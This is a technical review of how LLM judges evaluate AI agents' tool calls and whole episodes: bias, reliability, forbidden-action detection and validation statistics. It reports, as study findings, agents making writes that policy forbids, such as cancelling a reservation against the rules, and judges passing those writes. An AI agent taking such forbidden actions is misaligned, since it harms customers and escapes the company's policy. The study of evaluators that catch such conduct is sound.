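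Limiting the judge to the labels "success" and "failure" also lowered its specificity on the web tasks from 47% to 36%, probably because it passed doubtful cases that it would otherwise have called partial successes. An equivalence prompt could likewise offer "partly equivalent" as a third verdict, as long as the evaluator decides in advance to count it as a rejection.

A reference should weaken agreement bias, because it already describes a correct result. With a reference, Zhao and colleagues' judge of final answers was not noticeably lenient, but PluginEval's judge may still have passed many calls with wrong arguments. An evaluator could adapt the two-step method by asking the judge which differences from the reference would matter and only then showing it the agent's call, though Andrade and colleagues didn't test this version.

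### Why a repeatable verdict can still be wrong

Test-retest reliability measures how consistently a judge repeats its verdict on the same input. Norman and colleagues ran judges three to five times on each item, with temperature set to 0 and without reusing stored replies. Qwen 3 8B had the highest reliability of the 16 judges tested, at 0.992, but also the largest position bias. On a benchmark of answers that are objectively right or wrong, its kappa was only 0.29. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a reliability of 0.988 and the second-largest position bias.

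A judge can be both consistent and biased. For example, a judge that always chose the first answer would give the same verdict every time. Repeating the check can therefore reveal random errors but not systematic ones.

Poor repeatability does limit accuracy. Suppose each item has one correct verdict, and a judge gives the same verdict on two independent runs for only 70% of items. If the judge is right with probability q on every item, the two runs differ with probability

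2q(1 − q) = 0.30

which gives q ≈ 0.82 at best. Letting q vary between items can only lower the average, so this judge can't be right more than about 82% of the time. An evaluator can therefore use a repeat test to rule out a judge, but needs correct labels to approve one.

Norman and colleagues also report that raw agreement with people on MT-Bench was 34 to 41 points higher than kappa. They attribute the gap to chance agreement, but chance can't explain all of it. With three equally common labels, 85% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.78, whereas the judges with roughly that agreement had kappas near 0.5. The rest of the gap probably arises because kappa includes comparisons that people called a tie and the raw figure leaves them out.

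### Reworded prompts and updated models

Bellibatlu and colleagues tested whether 25 judges gave the same verdict when the question had different wording but the same meaning. One pair of prompts asked whether a statement was "factually correct" or "accurate", with a yes or no answer. Each judge also answered the identical prompt twice, so that the researchers could subtract its ordinary inconsistency:

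cost of rewording = agreement between repeats − agreement between wordings

Among judges consistent enough to measure, rewording the prompt lowered self-agreement by an average of 5.7 points on yes-or-no questions about facts and 18.1 points on ratings from 1 to 5. Yes-or-no verdicts are therefore the safer format, but some judges were still sensitive to wording. Llama 3 8B agreed with itself on 99.8% of the factual questions when the prompt stayed the same and 88.4% when the wording changed, compared with 99.2% and 97.6% for Gemini 3.7 Flash. Nobody independently confirmed that the paired prompts meant the same thing, so a few of the changed verdicts may have been reasonable.

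*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found a larger effect in comparisons of two answers, where a new prompt reversed the majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 49%.

Updating the judge's model can change its verdicts more than rewording does. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared how old and new versions of three open models scored the same machine-learning research proposals. Qwen became more lenient by about a third of a standard deviation. Gemma seemed to become stricter, but the change was small and uncertain on the main set. Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although it still wrote a different and relevant justification for each. It still distinguished good from bad in code reviews, so a test on that task wouldn't have revealed the problem with proposals.

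Newer versions of a judge model don't reliably agree better with people. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay grading, agreement with human scores rose slightly from Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5, then fell by about 0.1 with 4.6. Companies can also update a hosted model without changing its name. Evaluators should fix the exact version where possible, and run the old and new judges on the same labelled calls before switching. Zhang and Yang suggest about 200 test calls, which is enough to show whether the new judge still separates good items from bad, ranks them differently, or has only become stricter or more lenient. Adjusting the scores can correct only a change in strictness.

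### Remedies for an equivalence check

Text inside an output can also sway a judge, according to research cited in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026), and no single remedy works for every bias.

Swapping the order addresses only position bias, but it takes little extra compute. For an equivalence check, the evaluator can present the candidate and the reference in both orders, as the Ragas metric does. In the experiments on score lists, three random orderings gave about two-thirds of the improvement that ten did. Agreement with people improved mainly for judges with a strong bias.

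Using a judge from a different model family reduces self-preference and may avoid some shared mistakes. It doesn't eliminate agreement bias, which Andrade and colleagues found even when the judge and agent came from different families. In Pombal and colleagues' study, a panel of five families reduced self-preference but didn't remove it. Yang and colleagues found that repeated votes from one small model raised its accuracy only from 46.3% to 47.5% with three votes and 48.2% with five, because its errors were nearly the same each time. Mixed panels also gained less than they would have if their members' errors had been independent.

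Fixed rubrics make verdicts easier to inspect, but Pombal and colleagues found self-preference even when judges used objective criteria. On Andrade and colleagues' web tasks, judges caught 47% of failures with an ordinary prompt, 53% with detailed criteria for the benchmark, and 71% with the two-step method. For equivalence checks, the two-step method is the most promising of these remedies because it directly targets false acceptances.

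*Beyond Consensus* (2025) tested LLM judges on feedback about 366 faulty student programs. The judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. A "minority veto", in which a few rejections overrule the other judges, worked better than a majority vote, but it also adds false rejections. If any one of three judges can reject a call, and each wrongly rejects 3% of correct calls, the panel may reject up to 9% of them. Over five calls, the panel could fail as many as 38% of fully correct episodes, so a veto makes most sense for single high-stakes calls, such as a payment.

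## Judging whole episodes and forbidden actions

An agent can fail an episode even when it makes an equivalent of every reference call. Suppose a user asks for a room at Harbor House, and the agent books it but also cancels the user's reservation in Boston. The booking matches the reference, but the cancellation matches no reference call, so a judge that only compares pairs of calls misses it. The agent's polite, accurate closing message about Harbor House doesn't reveal it either. Sometimes the reference contains no write calls because company policy forbids the user's request and the agent should refuse.

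An agent can also complete the task in a way that the reference doesn't include. Mohammadi tried a rule that required agents to call the simulated refund desk's tools in a set order. The rule caught all 50 planted cases of a wrong tool and flagged none of the 100 scripted correct runs, but it also flagged 27 of 47 real-agent runs that the ordinary rule-based checker had passed. A judge of whole episodes therefore has to work out what the agent did overall and whether that was allowed.

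### Four evaluators on 2,160 episodes

The fullest test of such judges is *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini each acted as the agent on 50 airline and 40 retail tasks from τ²-bench, three times under each of four set-ups with progressively stronger safeguards. Four evaluators scored all 2,160 episodes:

- **State comparison** used the benchmark's own references.
- **The judge**, GPT-4.1 mini, read the customer's instructions and the transcript with its tool calls, but had neither the reference nor the company's policy.
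- **The judge with the policy** had the same prompt plus the full policy document.
- **A one-bit rule** made no model call. It passed an episode if the agent wrote to the database when the reference includes a write, or left the database alone when the reference has none.

In one airline episode, a customer asks the agent to cancel a reservation, which the policy doesn't allow. The agent cancels it anyway, and the conversation ends pleasantly. State comparison and the one-bit rule fail the episode, but the judge passes it.

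The judge agreed with state comparison on only 56.2% of episodes, and nearly all the disagreements came from the judge being more lenient. It passed 929 of the 1,007 episodes that state comparison failed, and failed only 17 of those that state comparison passed. Cohen's kappa, calculated from these counts, is about 0.07. The judge passed about 96% of all episodes, and a judge that passed every episode would have agreed with state comparison almost as often (53.4%). The judge graded each episode twice and gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time, but this partly reflects its high pass rate, since two independent judges that each passed 96% of episodes would agree about 92% of the time.

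State comparison also makes mistakes, so two people labelled 120 of the episodes without seeing the reference or any evaluator's verdict. They judged whether the agent had handled the request correctly (including by properly refusing it), whether it had followed the policy, and whether it had been right to write or not to write. They disagreed on at least one of these for 62 episodes and resolved the disagreements in a meeting. The annotators were the paper's author and a colleague.

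The table uses the labels for handling the request, weighted to represent all 2,160 episodes. The sensitivities and specificities are calculated from the published error shares. The judges in the table read complete transcripts, whereas the evaluator in the main run shortened long ones.

| Evaluator | Sensitivity | Specificity | Forbidden writes passed (of 11) |
|---|---|---|---|
| State comparison | 80% | 84% | 0 |
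| One-bit rule | 97% | 50% | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 98% | 11% | 10 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, with policy | 100% | 11% | 11 |
| GPT-4.1 | 91% | 23% | 9 |
| GPT-4.1, with policy | 92% | 21% | 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 77% | 70% | 6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | 26% | 100% | 0 |

### Eleven forbidden writes

The last column covers 11 episodes in which the agent changed the database when it should have refused. With shortened transcripts, GPT-4.1 mini passed all 11, with or without the policy, so missing text explains little of the failure. The mistake is more understandable when the judge doesn't have the policy, because the transcript shows a customer who asked for a cancellation and got one. It is more worrying that providing the policy made no difference for either GPT-4.1 model.

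GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger reasoning model, passed 6 of the 11 without the policy. With so few cases, its true pass rate could be anywhere from about 23% to 83%. With the policy, it caught all 11 but also failed 40 of the 55 episodes that the annotators considered right in every respect. Some of those rejections may be defensible, because the annotators had agreed to judge compliance by the final state and forgive missteps that the agent corrected, while a strict reader of the policy might count every skipped step. Nobody checked the 40 episodes for this. Policy compliance was hard to judge even on the annotators' terms. The kappa between the two annotators was only 0.31, and no evaluator did better than a rule that calls every episode compliant.

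The one-bit rule's perfect score on forbidden writes can't be fairly compared with the judges' scores. The rule uses the reference to determine whether each task expects a write, and the judges weren't allowed to see that reference. The rule's score is also guaranteed by the definition of a forbidden write. An episode counted as one if the annotators thought the decision to write was wrong and the reference contained no write, and the rule fails every episode that meets the second condition.

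A better test is the set of 53 episodes where the annotators thought the decision about writing was wrong for any reason. State comparison marked 40 of them as failures, GPT-5.6 Sol without the policy 34, the one-bit rule 24, and GPT-4.1 mini between 6 and 9. Most of the episodes the rule missed called for a write and got one with the wrong content or at the wrong time. Sol caught more bad decisions than the rule, but it also failed 11 of the 55 fully correct episodes, compared with 2 for the rule.

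The rule is still worth having because the one bit it requires, whether a request should lead to a write, is easy to supply. Even an airline with no reference database can often specify which kinds of request should lead to one. This is harder when the answer depends on the customer's fare or booking date, as it did for many of the forbidden writes. Without safeguards, agents made a forbidden write in 58 of 300 airline episodes and in only 2 of 240 retail episodes, where few tasks call for a refusal.

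### A judge that checks the write first

The safeguards in the same experiment also relied on an LLM judge. Before each write, GPT-4.1 mini read the policy and a digest of the conversation and decided whether the write was justified. In the strictest set-up, a write that it kept rejecting never ran.

Forbidden writes didn't fall significantly. In retail with GPT-4.1 as the agent, the strictest safeguard seemed to do harm. It turned 17 outcomes that the one-bit rule had passed into failures and 4 failures into passes, although this difference wasn't significant after correction for the number of tests. In one episode, the judge rejected a legitimate change to an order five times, mostly because it saw no confirmation that the order was still pending. The tool result did confirm this, at character 950, but the digest kept only the first 800 characters of each message. In another episode, the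 digest had dropped the messages in which the customer proved their identity.

The same failure led four judges to reject the rental-car ID, which lay beyond their cut-off. About 59% of retail tool results were longer than 800 characters, compared with 28% in the airline tasks. An evaluator can check for this problem before running any judge by measuring how often the input limit truncates tool results.

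### Faults that leave the outcome intact

Of Mohammadi's 300 planted faults, 175 did not affect the outcome, as when a correct refund was issued without the eligibility check. The other 125 produced a wrong refund or left out a required action.

The judge that saw only the request and the final reply flagged 84% of the faults that spoiled the outcome and 45% of those that didn't. But it also flagged many of the matching correct runs, as many as 76% in one scenario. It flagged runs with outcome-spoiling faults only 39 points more often than their correct counterparts, and runs with other faults only 5 points more often. When told to check every step, the same model flagged 98% of the faults that spoiled the outcome and 77% of the others.

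False alarms matter more in a deployed service, where most runs are fine. If 5% of runs were faulty, 9% of the reply-only judge's flags would mark real faults. For the step-by-step judge, that share would be 100% at its measured false-alarm rate of zero, but 55% at the upper limit of 3.6%.

### Where judges agree closely with people

Other judges of whole episodes do far better. *EVIDENT* (Nam, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 220 tasks on real English and Korean websites and had the judge decide whether the agent had seen evidence for its answer. In one task, a user with no technical background wants a beginner's course in data analytics. The agent waits on Coursera's home page, never opens a course, and confidently recommends one as suitable for beginners. The recommendation may be good, but the agent didn't verify it.

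For every task, people wrote down the facts that an agent must see before answering. The judge then works in three steps:

1. It turns each screenshot into text, including descriptions of icons and photographs.
2. It links the required facts, and the claims in the agent's answer, to passages in that text.
3. It checks whether the linked passages support them, and gives the episode one of four labels: failed, succeeded without the required evidence, saw the evidence but claimed more than it showed, or fully supported.

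On 126 episodes, three judges gave the same label as people 88% to 92% of the time, with kappas of 0.82 to 0.87. Much of this agreement came from the first step, which extracts text from the screenshots. Agreement was 89% to 97% with the extracted text, depending on the length of the episode, but only 58% to 72% with the screenshots. The judges did worst on tasks that depend on images. In one, a product photo supported the agent's description of a table, but the extracted text left out the table's shape, so all three judges missed that the answer was fully supported.

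The main judge also flagged 27 of one agent's episodes as successes that lacked the required evidence. Three people reviewed all 27 and confirmed 25. They reviewed only flagged episodes, so their review can't show how many such cases the judge missed.

Ning, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *iPrefBench*, report the closest agreement. Their agents operate a simulated iPhone for a user who makes incomplete requests, such as "book me my usual restaurant for tomorrow". The agent can find the restaurant in the user's history but has to ask about the time and the number of guests. The judge, Claude Sonnet 5, marks about five criteria per task, such as whether a reservation exists and whether it is for the right restaurant. It sees every action and screenshot, the user's profile, and the details the user had in mind.

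The judge agreed with human annotators on 95.7% of the criteria (kappa 0.89) and on the overall result of 97 of 100 episodes (kappa 0.94). Each episode had only one annotator, so agreement between annotators was not measured. The annotators marked the same criteria as the judge, so the kappa measures how well the judge applies the checklist, not whether the checklist is complete. If the agent made the reservation but also cancelled another one, the judge and the annotator could both correctly mark every criterion as met, unless a criterion ruled out the cancellation.

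### How judge errors reorder agents

A judge that errs on 10% or 20% of episodes may still be good enough to rank agents, depending on which episodes it gets wrong. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, collected 931 episodes of agents using Android apps. Two to four people labelled each episode a success or a failure, and pairs of labellers agreed 88.4% of the time. Pairing each of six judging methods with each of five models gave 30 judges, whose accuracy ranged from 76.4% to 90.9%.

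They then ranked 24 entries, each a model on one of six benchmarks, by the success rates each judge gave them. Some entries were as many as 13 places away from their rank under human labels. The table shows five of the judges. A rank correlation of 1 means the judge's order matches the human one, and the last column is the average error in an entry's success rate.

| Method and model | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity | Rank correlation | Error in success rate |
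|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple baseline, Gemini 3 Flash | 90.9% | 96.3% | 84.7% | 0.97 | 6.4 points |
| AgentRewardBench, Gemini 3 Flash | 89.3% | 91.7% | 86.7% | 0.97 | 4.0 points |
| SPA-Bench, Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 80.1% | 98.2% | 59.8% | 0.92 | 17.3 points |
| AndroidArena, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.0% | 66.9% | 92.7% | 0.69 | 14.8 points |
| A3 (final state), GPT-5 mini | 76.4% | 61.9% | 92.7% | 0.77 | 14.2 points |

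The third and fourth judges are about equally accurate, but the lenient one nearly preserves the ranking while the strict one changes it substantially. A judge that inflates every entry's success rate by a similar amount barely changes the ranking, even though the rates themselves are badly wrong. The strict judge's false rejections must have lowered some entries' rates much more than others'.

Even a correlation of 0.97 may overstate how reliable a judge is. The 24 entries mix easy and hard benchmarks, with human-labelled success rates from 14% to 89%, so a judge can correlate well with the human labels despite some errors. On a leaderboard where five agents are within a few points of each other, the same errors could easily change which one ranks first.

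The simple baseline gives a model a short prompt with the task, the actions and up to 48 screenshots. It matched or beat the more elaborate methods with three of the five models and came close with the other two. The choice of model also affected the kind of error. On the episodes that at least four of the five existing methods got wrong, GPT-5 mini made 30 false rejections and 18 false acceptances, while Qwen made 7 false rejections and 71 false acceptances. GPT-5 mini often looked only at the last screen and missed that the agent had finished earlier. Qwen accepted half-finished work or overlooked conditions in the request, such as that the car park be the *nearest* one.

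Wang and colleagues also trained an agent using each of three judges as the reward. The agent's success rate was 45.4% with the most accurate judge, 42.6% and 39.9% with the other two, and 54.6% with a rule-based checker. The checker had an advantage because it also measured the final result.

### What the judge knows beforehand

Agreement with people tends to rise with how much of the standard somebody has spelled out for the judge:

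| Study | What the judge has besides the episode | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Ning and colleagues | Criteria and intended values | 97% |
| Nam and colleagues | Facts the agent had to see | 88–92% |
| Wang and colleagues | The task | 76–91% |
| *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* | The customer's instructions, with or without the policy | 58–74% |

These studies differ in their models, tasks and labels, so the table can't prove that the checklists cause the difference. The last study also relies on older judges, though its strongest one is recent and still reached only 74%. But there is good reason to expect checklists to help. A judge with a list of intended values only has to find items such as a restaurant's name on a screen, while one with a policy document has to find the clauses that apply, look up the facts they depend on, and work out what the agent should have done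 before comparing that with what it did. A mistake at any of these steps can change the verdict.

Forbidden actions are even harder to judge, because the customer wants something the rules don't allow. A judge can catch a wrong restaurant booking by comparing it with the request, but a refund that breaks the rules gives the customer what they wanted, and the evidence against it may be a single fare class in a long tool result.

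An evaluator could make the second kind of task more like the first by having a program list every successful write in an episode, since the log records them all. For each write, the judge would have to name the part of the request that called for it, the policy condition that allowed it, and the tool result showing that the condition held. The judge would then at least have to consider the cancelled Boston reservation. None of these studies tested such a prompt, and *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* treats turning policy clauses into individual checks as the main unsolved problem.

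### Judges that inspect the environment

Some facts aren't in the transcript. A log of mouse clicks may not show whether the agent saved a spreadsheet with the right formula, but a judge with tools can open the file and check. Researchers call this set-up "agent-as-a-judge" because the judge is also an agent that decides what to inspect.

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AJ-Bench*, tested it on 516 runs of 155 tasks, covering web research, files and databases, and office documents. For the last two groups, they replayed each run's actions in a fresh environment to restore its final state, then let the judge explore it. They measured the judges by F1, which combines both kinds of error:

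F1 = 2 × correct runs accepted / (2 × correct runs accepted + false acceptances + false rejections)

The table gives F1 × 100 for two models, each with and without tools.

| Tasks | GPT-5 mini, no tools | GPT-5 mini, tools | DeepSeek-V3.2, no tools | DeepSeek-V3.2, tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad web search | 60.8 | 65.9 | 63.7 | 72.5 |
| Deep web search | 68.4 | 75.7 | 62.9 | 82.1 |
| Files | 60.4 | 67.5 | 60.3 | 72.6 |
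| Postgres database | 65.5 | 67.3 | 66.3 | 72.7 |
| Slides | 45.1 | 76.3 | 58.4 | 83.1 |
| Text documents | 48.4 | 72.2 | 69.8 | 78.6 |
| Spreadsheets | 64.4 | 81.9 | 70.1 | 79.7 |
| Average | 59.0 | 72.4 | 64.5 | 77.3 |

Tools helped both models on every kind of task, by about 13 points on average. The gain was largest for slides and smallest for the database, probably because a database log already contains the query results as text, while a log of clicks contains little information about the finished document.

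The database results are the most relevant to tool calls, and they are modest. If half the runs are correct, a judge that accepts every run gets an F1 of 67. Shi and colleagues kept roughly equal numbers of successes and failures for the database tasks, so GPT-5 mini with tools did no better on them than accepting every run would. A stronger model can also make up for missing tools. Gemini 3 Pro averaged 75.1 without tools, which beat GPT-5 mini with tools but not DeepSeek.

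The judge scored higher when allowed more rounds of inspection, especially from a low starting point. More reasoning didn't reliably help. GPT-5 mini with tools averaged 72.4 on its low reasoning setting, 76.0 on medium and 73.8 on high. Six language models voted on the labels for broad web search, so those results partly measure agreement with other models.

A judge with read-only access to a booking service could look up the user's reservations after the episode and find that the one in Boston was gone. It would still need the policy to know whether the agent was allowed to cancel it, and the current record may no longer show the fare rules or booking status from when the agent acted. The evaluator therefore also has to save the state from before the episode and give the judge read-only tools for both copies.

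## Validating a judge prompt against human labels

LLM judges of whole episodes agreed with people on anywhere from 58% to 97% of cases, and an evaluator with different tools and a new prompt can't assume either figure. Evaluators can only learn how often their judge agrees with people by comparing it with human labels on their own tool calls. Most mistakes in this comparison make the judge look better than it is.

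### Six steps, in order

Suppose an evaluator wants a judge to compare hotel searches and bookings with references.

1. Write the labelling rule. It defines which differences matter and settles the cases the evaluator can foresee, such as "NYC", an omitted default or a wider range of dates. The annotators and the judge need the same rule. Otherwise some of their disagreements will be about the rule, and a better model won't remove them.
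2. Sample pairs of calls. A random sample consists mostly of easy passes, so the evaluator adds near-misses, such as a booking that is one day off, and rare failures, such as a duplicate booking. The evaluator also records how common each group is in the logs, because the final figures depend on it.
3. Have at least two people label every pair blind, without seeing the judge's verdict or each other's labels. Reviewers who see the verdict first tend to go along with it, which probably flattered the judge in PluginEval's audit. With only one annotator, nobody can tell a judge's error from an annotator's slip.
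4. Settle the disagreements. The annotators record how often they agreed, then discuss each case. Some disagreements are slips, but others expose a gap in the rule. A majority vote would produce a label without closing the gap.
5. Revise the prompt on one part of the data. All pairs from the same episode should go into the same part, or the evaluator will tune the prompt on near-copies of the test cases.
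6. Measure the judge once on the rest.

Evaluators are probably most tempted to skip the last step and report the best score from many prompts tested on the same pairs. Suppose twenty prompts would each agree with people on 85% of all pairs, and their errors are independent. On a set of 100 pairs, the best prompt will score about 91% by luck. Real prompts make many of the same errors, so luck usually inflates the best score by less.

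*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) reports results for two prompt changes that could be tried in the fifth step. Adding four labelled examples improved nearly all the judges tested this way, while asking for step-by-step reasoning made many of them worse. Any examples added in this step have to come from the part of the data reserved for revision.

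Near-misses can be slow to find by reading logs. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of harmful social behaviour in chatbots, took its near-misses from conversations on which two automatic filters disagreed. An evaluator of tool calls could pick pairs that fail an exact match but return the same response, or pairs on which two judges disagree. This won't find errors that both checks share, so the random part of the sample is still necessary.

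### Two judges in MM-ToolSandBox

*MM-ToolSandBox* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2026) validated two judges on the same 100 episodes, with very different results. The benchmark tests agents that read photographs and screenshots and call tools in a simulator, while another model plays the user. The agent judge decides whether the agent did everything right, and the user judge decides whether the simulated user behaved plausibly.

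For the agent judge, three experts labelled all 100 episodes without seeing its verdicts. They used the same instructions and record of database changes as the judge. By majority vote, they passed 44 episodes and failed 56. The table compares four models as the agent judge, with error counts calculated from the published rates.

| Agent judge | Agreement | Kappa | False acceptances (of 56) | False rejections (of 44) |
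|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 86% | 0.71 | 2 | 12 |
| Qwen 3.5-397B | 87% | 0.74 | 10 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 84% | 0.68 | 9 | 7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 80% | 0.58 | 2 | 18 |

Qwen has the highest kappa, but it accepts five times as many failed episodes as Sonnet. Ma, Feng and colleagues made Sonnet the default because they preferred a strict judge, a choice that agreement and kappa alone would not have supported. They used the same 100 episodes to choose among the three proprietary models and to evaluate the winner, so its 86% is probably slightly too high.

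The user judge, also Claude 4.5 Sonnet, agreed with the human label on 77 of the 100 episodes, but its kappa was only 0.142. The human label was a pass for 90 episodes. These three figures are enough to reconstruct every count. Rearranging the formula for kappa gives the agreement expected by chance:

pₑ = (pₒ − κ) / (1 − κ) = (0.77 − 0.142) / (1 − 0.142) = 0.732

If the judge passes a share x of the episodes, chance agreement is also 0.9x + 0.1(1 − x), so x is 0.79. Let a be the number of episodes that both pass, and c the number of failures that the judge passes. Then a + c = 79, and a + (10 − c) = 77, so a is 73 and c is 6. The result matches the published table:

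| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human passes | 73 | 17 | 90 |
| Human fails | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Total | 79 | 21 | 100 |

The judge caught only 4 of the 10 failures, and 17 of the 21 episodes it flagged were not failures. It agreed with the human on 77 of the 100 episodes, fewer than the 90 it would have matched by passing every episode.

Ma, Feng and colleagues attribute the low kappa to the rarity of failures. Rarity can indeed pull kappa down. Take a hypothetical judge that accepts 95% of correct items and rejects 95% of wrong ones:

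| Share of correct items | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 0.90 |
| 90% | 95% | 0.76 |
| 98% | 95% | 0.41 |

The judge is equally good in every row, so a low kappa on unbalanced data doesn't prove that a judge is bad. But the rarity of failures explains little of the user judge's low kappa. At the same error rates, its kappa would be only 0.21 on a sample with equal numbers of passes and failures. Its sensitivity of 81% and specificity of 40% describe it better than either summary figure. However, ten failures are too few to pin down the specificity, which could be from about 12% to 74%.

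Some of the 17 false alarms may come from a difference in the labelling rules. The human rubric let mildly unnatural conversation pass, but the judge had to fail an episode if it failed any of four criteria, including that the user's messages sound human. Only one person labelled the simulated users, so it's unclear how often two people would have agreed.

The weak user judge undermines a later check in the same paper. Ma, Feng and colleagues removed every episode in which the judge flagged a user failure, and the agents' ranking barely changed, with two Qwen models swapping places by a fraction of a point. But at the error rates above, the simulated user had done nothing wrong in most of the removed episodes, and most episodes with a faulty simulated user stayed in.

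### What a sample can establish

Suppose a judge rejects all 50 wrong calls in a test set. If its true false-acceptance rate were 6%, the chance of this result would be 0.94⁵⁰, or about 4.5%. The evaluator can rule out rates above roughly 6% with 95% confidence, but can't rule out 3% or 4%. When a judge makes no errors on n items, the upper 95% limit on its error rate is approximately 3/n.

| Wrong calls, all rejected | Upper limit on false acceptance |
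|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

These are one-sided limits. A two-sided 95% interval is slightly wider and reaches 7.1% for 50 calls.

Only wrong calls count towards this limit. If 10% of an agent's calls are wrong, the evaluator needs about 500 randomly chosen calls to get 50 wrong ones. The calls also have to be independent. If an agent gets fifty bookings wrong because it misread one date format, they are closer to one independent test than to fifty.

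Once a judge makes a few errors, its true error rate becomes less certain. MM-ToolSandBox's agent judge accepted 2 of 56 failed episodes, or 3.6%, but the true rate could be as high as 12%. It also rejected 12 of 44 successful episodes, and the true rate of false rejection could be anywhere from about 15% to 43%. A sample of 100 episodes is enough to show that this judge is strict, but not to distinguish it from another judge whose agreement with human labels is two points lower.

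An evaluator should first decide what error rate is acceptable for the application. For a leaderboard of hotel searches, 50 wrong calls may be plenty to test the judge. To show that a judge accepts fewer than 1% of wrong payments, an evaluator needs to test it on 299 wrong payments, and the judge has to reject all of them.

### Reweighting a sample with extra near-misses

Adding extra near-misses to the sample gives the evaluator enough wrong calls to study, but it distorts the overall figures because the sample no longer has the same mix of pairs as the logs. Each labelled pair then needs a weight equal to the number of logged pairs it represents.

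Suppose the logs contain 1,800 routine pairs and 200 near-misses. If the evaluator labels 100 of each, each labeled routine pair represents 18 logged pairs, and each labeled near-miss represents 2.

| Group | Weight | Correct calls: accepted / total | Wrong calls: accepted / total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 18 | 97 / 98 | 1 / 2 |
| Near-miss | 2 | 34 / 40 | 15 / 60 |

Without weights, the judge agrees with people on 177 of 200 pairs, or 88.5%. With weights, agreement rises to 96.1%, because the judge does well on the routine pairs that dominate the logs. The false acceptance rate moves in the other direction. It is 16 of 62, or 26%, without weights, and

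(1 × 18 + 15 × 2) / (2 × 18 + 60 × 2) = 48/156, or 31%

with them. That estimate is fragile. If the judge had rejected one more routine call, it would have fallen to 19%.

The usual formula for the effective sample size shows how much precision the weights cost:

n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw²

For the 62 wrong calls, this is 156²/888, or about 27. If the estimate needs to be more precise, the evaluator should label more routine pairs, since each one has such a large weight. The results for each group are also worth reporting separately. This judge accepted a quarter of the wrong near-misses, and a developer would want to know that even if near-misses are rare.

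### Comparing a judge with the people who disagree

People don't always agree on whether two calls are equivalent, so a judge can't be expected to match every label. Evaluators usually compare the judge's agreement with people to people's agreement with each other. In MM-ToolSandBox, the experts' kappa with each other averaged 0.78, and Ma, Feng and colleagues describe the agent judge's kappa of 0.71 as close to that ceiling.

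The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the judge's measures agreement with the experts' majority verdict, while the experts' measures agreement between pairs of experts. In the published results, pairs of experts gave the same verdict on 89% or 90% of episodes, which means that all three agreed on 84 episodes and split two to one on the other 16. Each expert was therefore in the minority on 5 or 6 episodes, while the judge differed from the majority on 14.

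That comparison favours the experts, since each one's vote helps to form the majority. A fairer measure is how often the judge agreed with the average expert. This would be 90%, the same as the experts' agreement with each other, if all 14 of the judge's disagreements with the majority were on split episodes, but only 81% if they were all on unanimous ones. The paper doesn't report how many were on unanimous episodes, which would be enough to calculate the rate.

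Calderon and colleagues turned this kind of comparison into a statistical procedure, the alternative annotator test. It needs at least three annotators and usually 50 to 100 items. The evaluator leaves out one annotator at a time and checks, for each item, whether the judge or that annotator agrees better with the others. Suppose Ana and Ben call two searches equivalent, Carl disagrees, and the judge agrees with Ana and Ben. With Carl left out, the judge matches both remaining labels and Carl matches neither, so the judge wins. With Ana left out, she and the judge each match one of the two remaining labels, so they tie.

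Let ρ_judge be the share of items on which the judge wins or ties, and ρ_human the same share for the absent annotator. The judge beats that annotator if the data show, with statistical significance, that

ρ_judge > ρ_human − ε

The allowance ε reflects how much cheaper a judge is than a person. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers. A judge passes if it beats at least half of the annotators, after a correction for testing several annotators.

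On unbalanced data, the basic version of the test can approve a useless judge. Suppose three experts each fail 10 of 100 episodes. A judge that accepts everything ties with an expert on every episode that expert passes and can lose only on the other 10. It therefore trails by at most 10 points, while the test allows a gap of 20 when the annotators are experts, and 100 episodes are enough to make the result significant. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge the problem and offer a version that gives more weight to items whose majority label is rare. If the experts agree on which 10 episodes fail, those episodes carry half the total weight, and the judge trails by 50 points.

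The original test works best when the same people label all the items, which is hard when a team divides the work. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. Its program repeatedly draws a random sample of items with at least three human labels each, replaces one label per item with the judge's, and measures how agreement among the labels changes. By default, the judge may increase disagreement by at most 10%. If human agreement is 0.78, disagreement is 0.22 and may rise to about 0.24, so agreement may fall to about 0.76.

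Judges passed this test in 71 of 201 judge-dataset combinations, and in 95 when each used its best prompt. About 100 items were often enough. Omar and colleagues recommend the test only where human agreement is at least 0.2, because below that the human labels contain little consensus for a judge to reproduce.

Both tests help an evaluator decide whether a judge can replace a typical annotator, but they don't measure the judge's false acceptance rate. A judge also scores higher on both tests if it shares the annotators' mistakes. If all three annotators wrongly assume that a tool recognizes "NYC", the judge scores best by assuming it too.

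### When both verdicts are reasonable

Annotators sometimes still disagree after careful discussion. Suppose a user asks for a hotel "near the station", the reference searches within one kilometre, and the agent searches within two. One annotator could accept this and another reject it without either making a mistake. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) study cases like this, where a rater could find more than one verdict reasonable. They argue that forcing each rater to pick one verdict can lead evaluators to choose the wrong judge.

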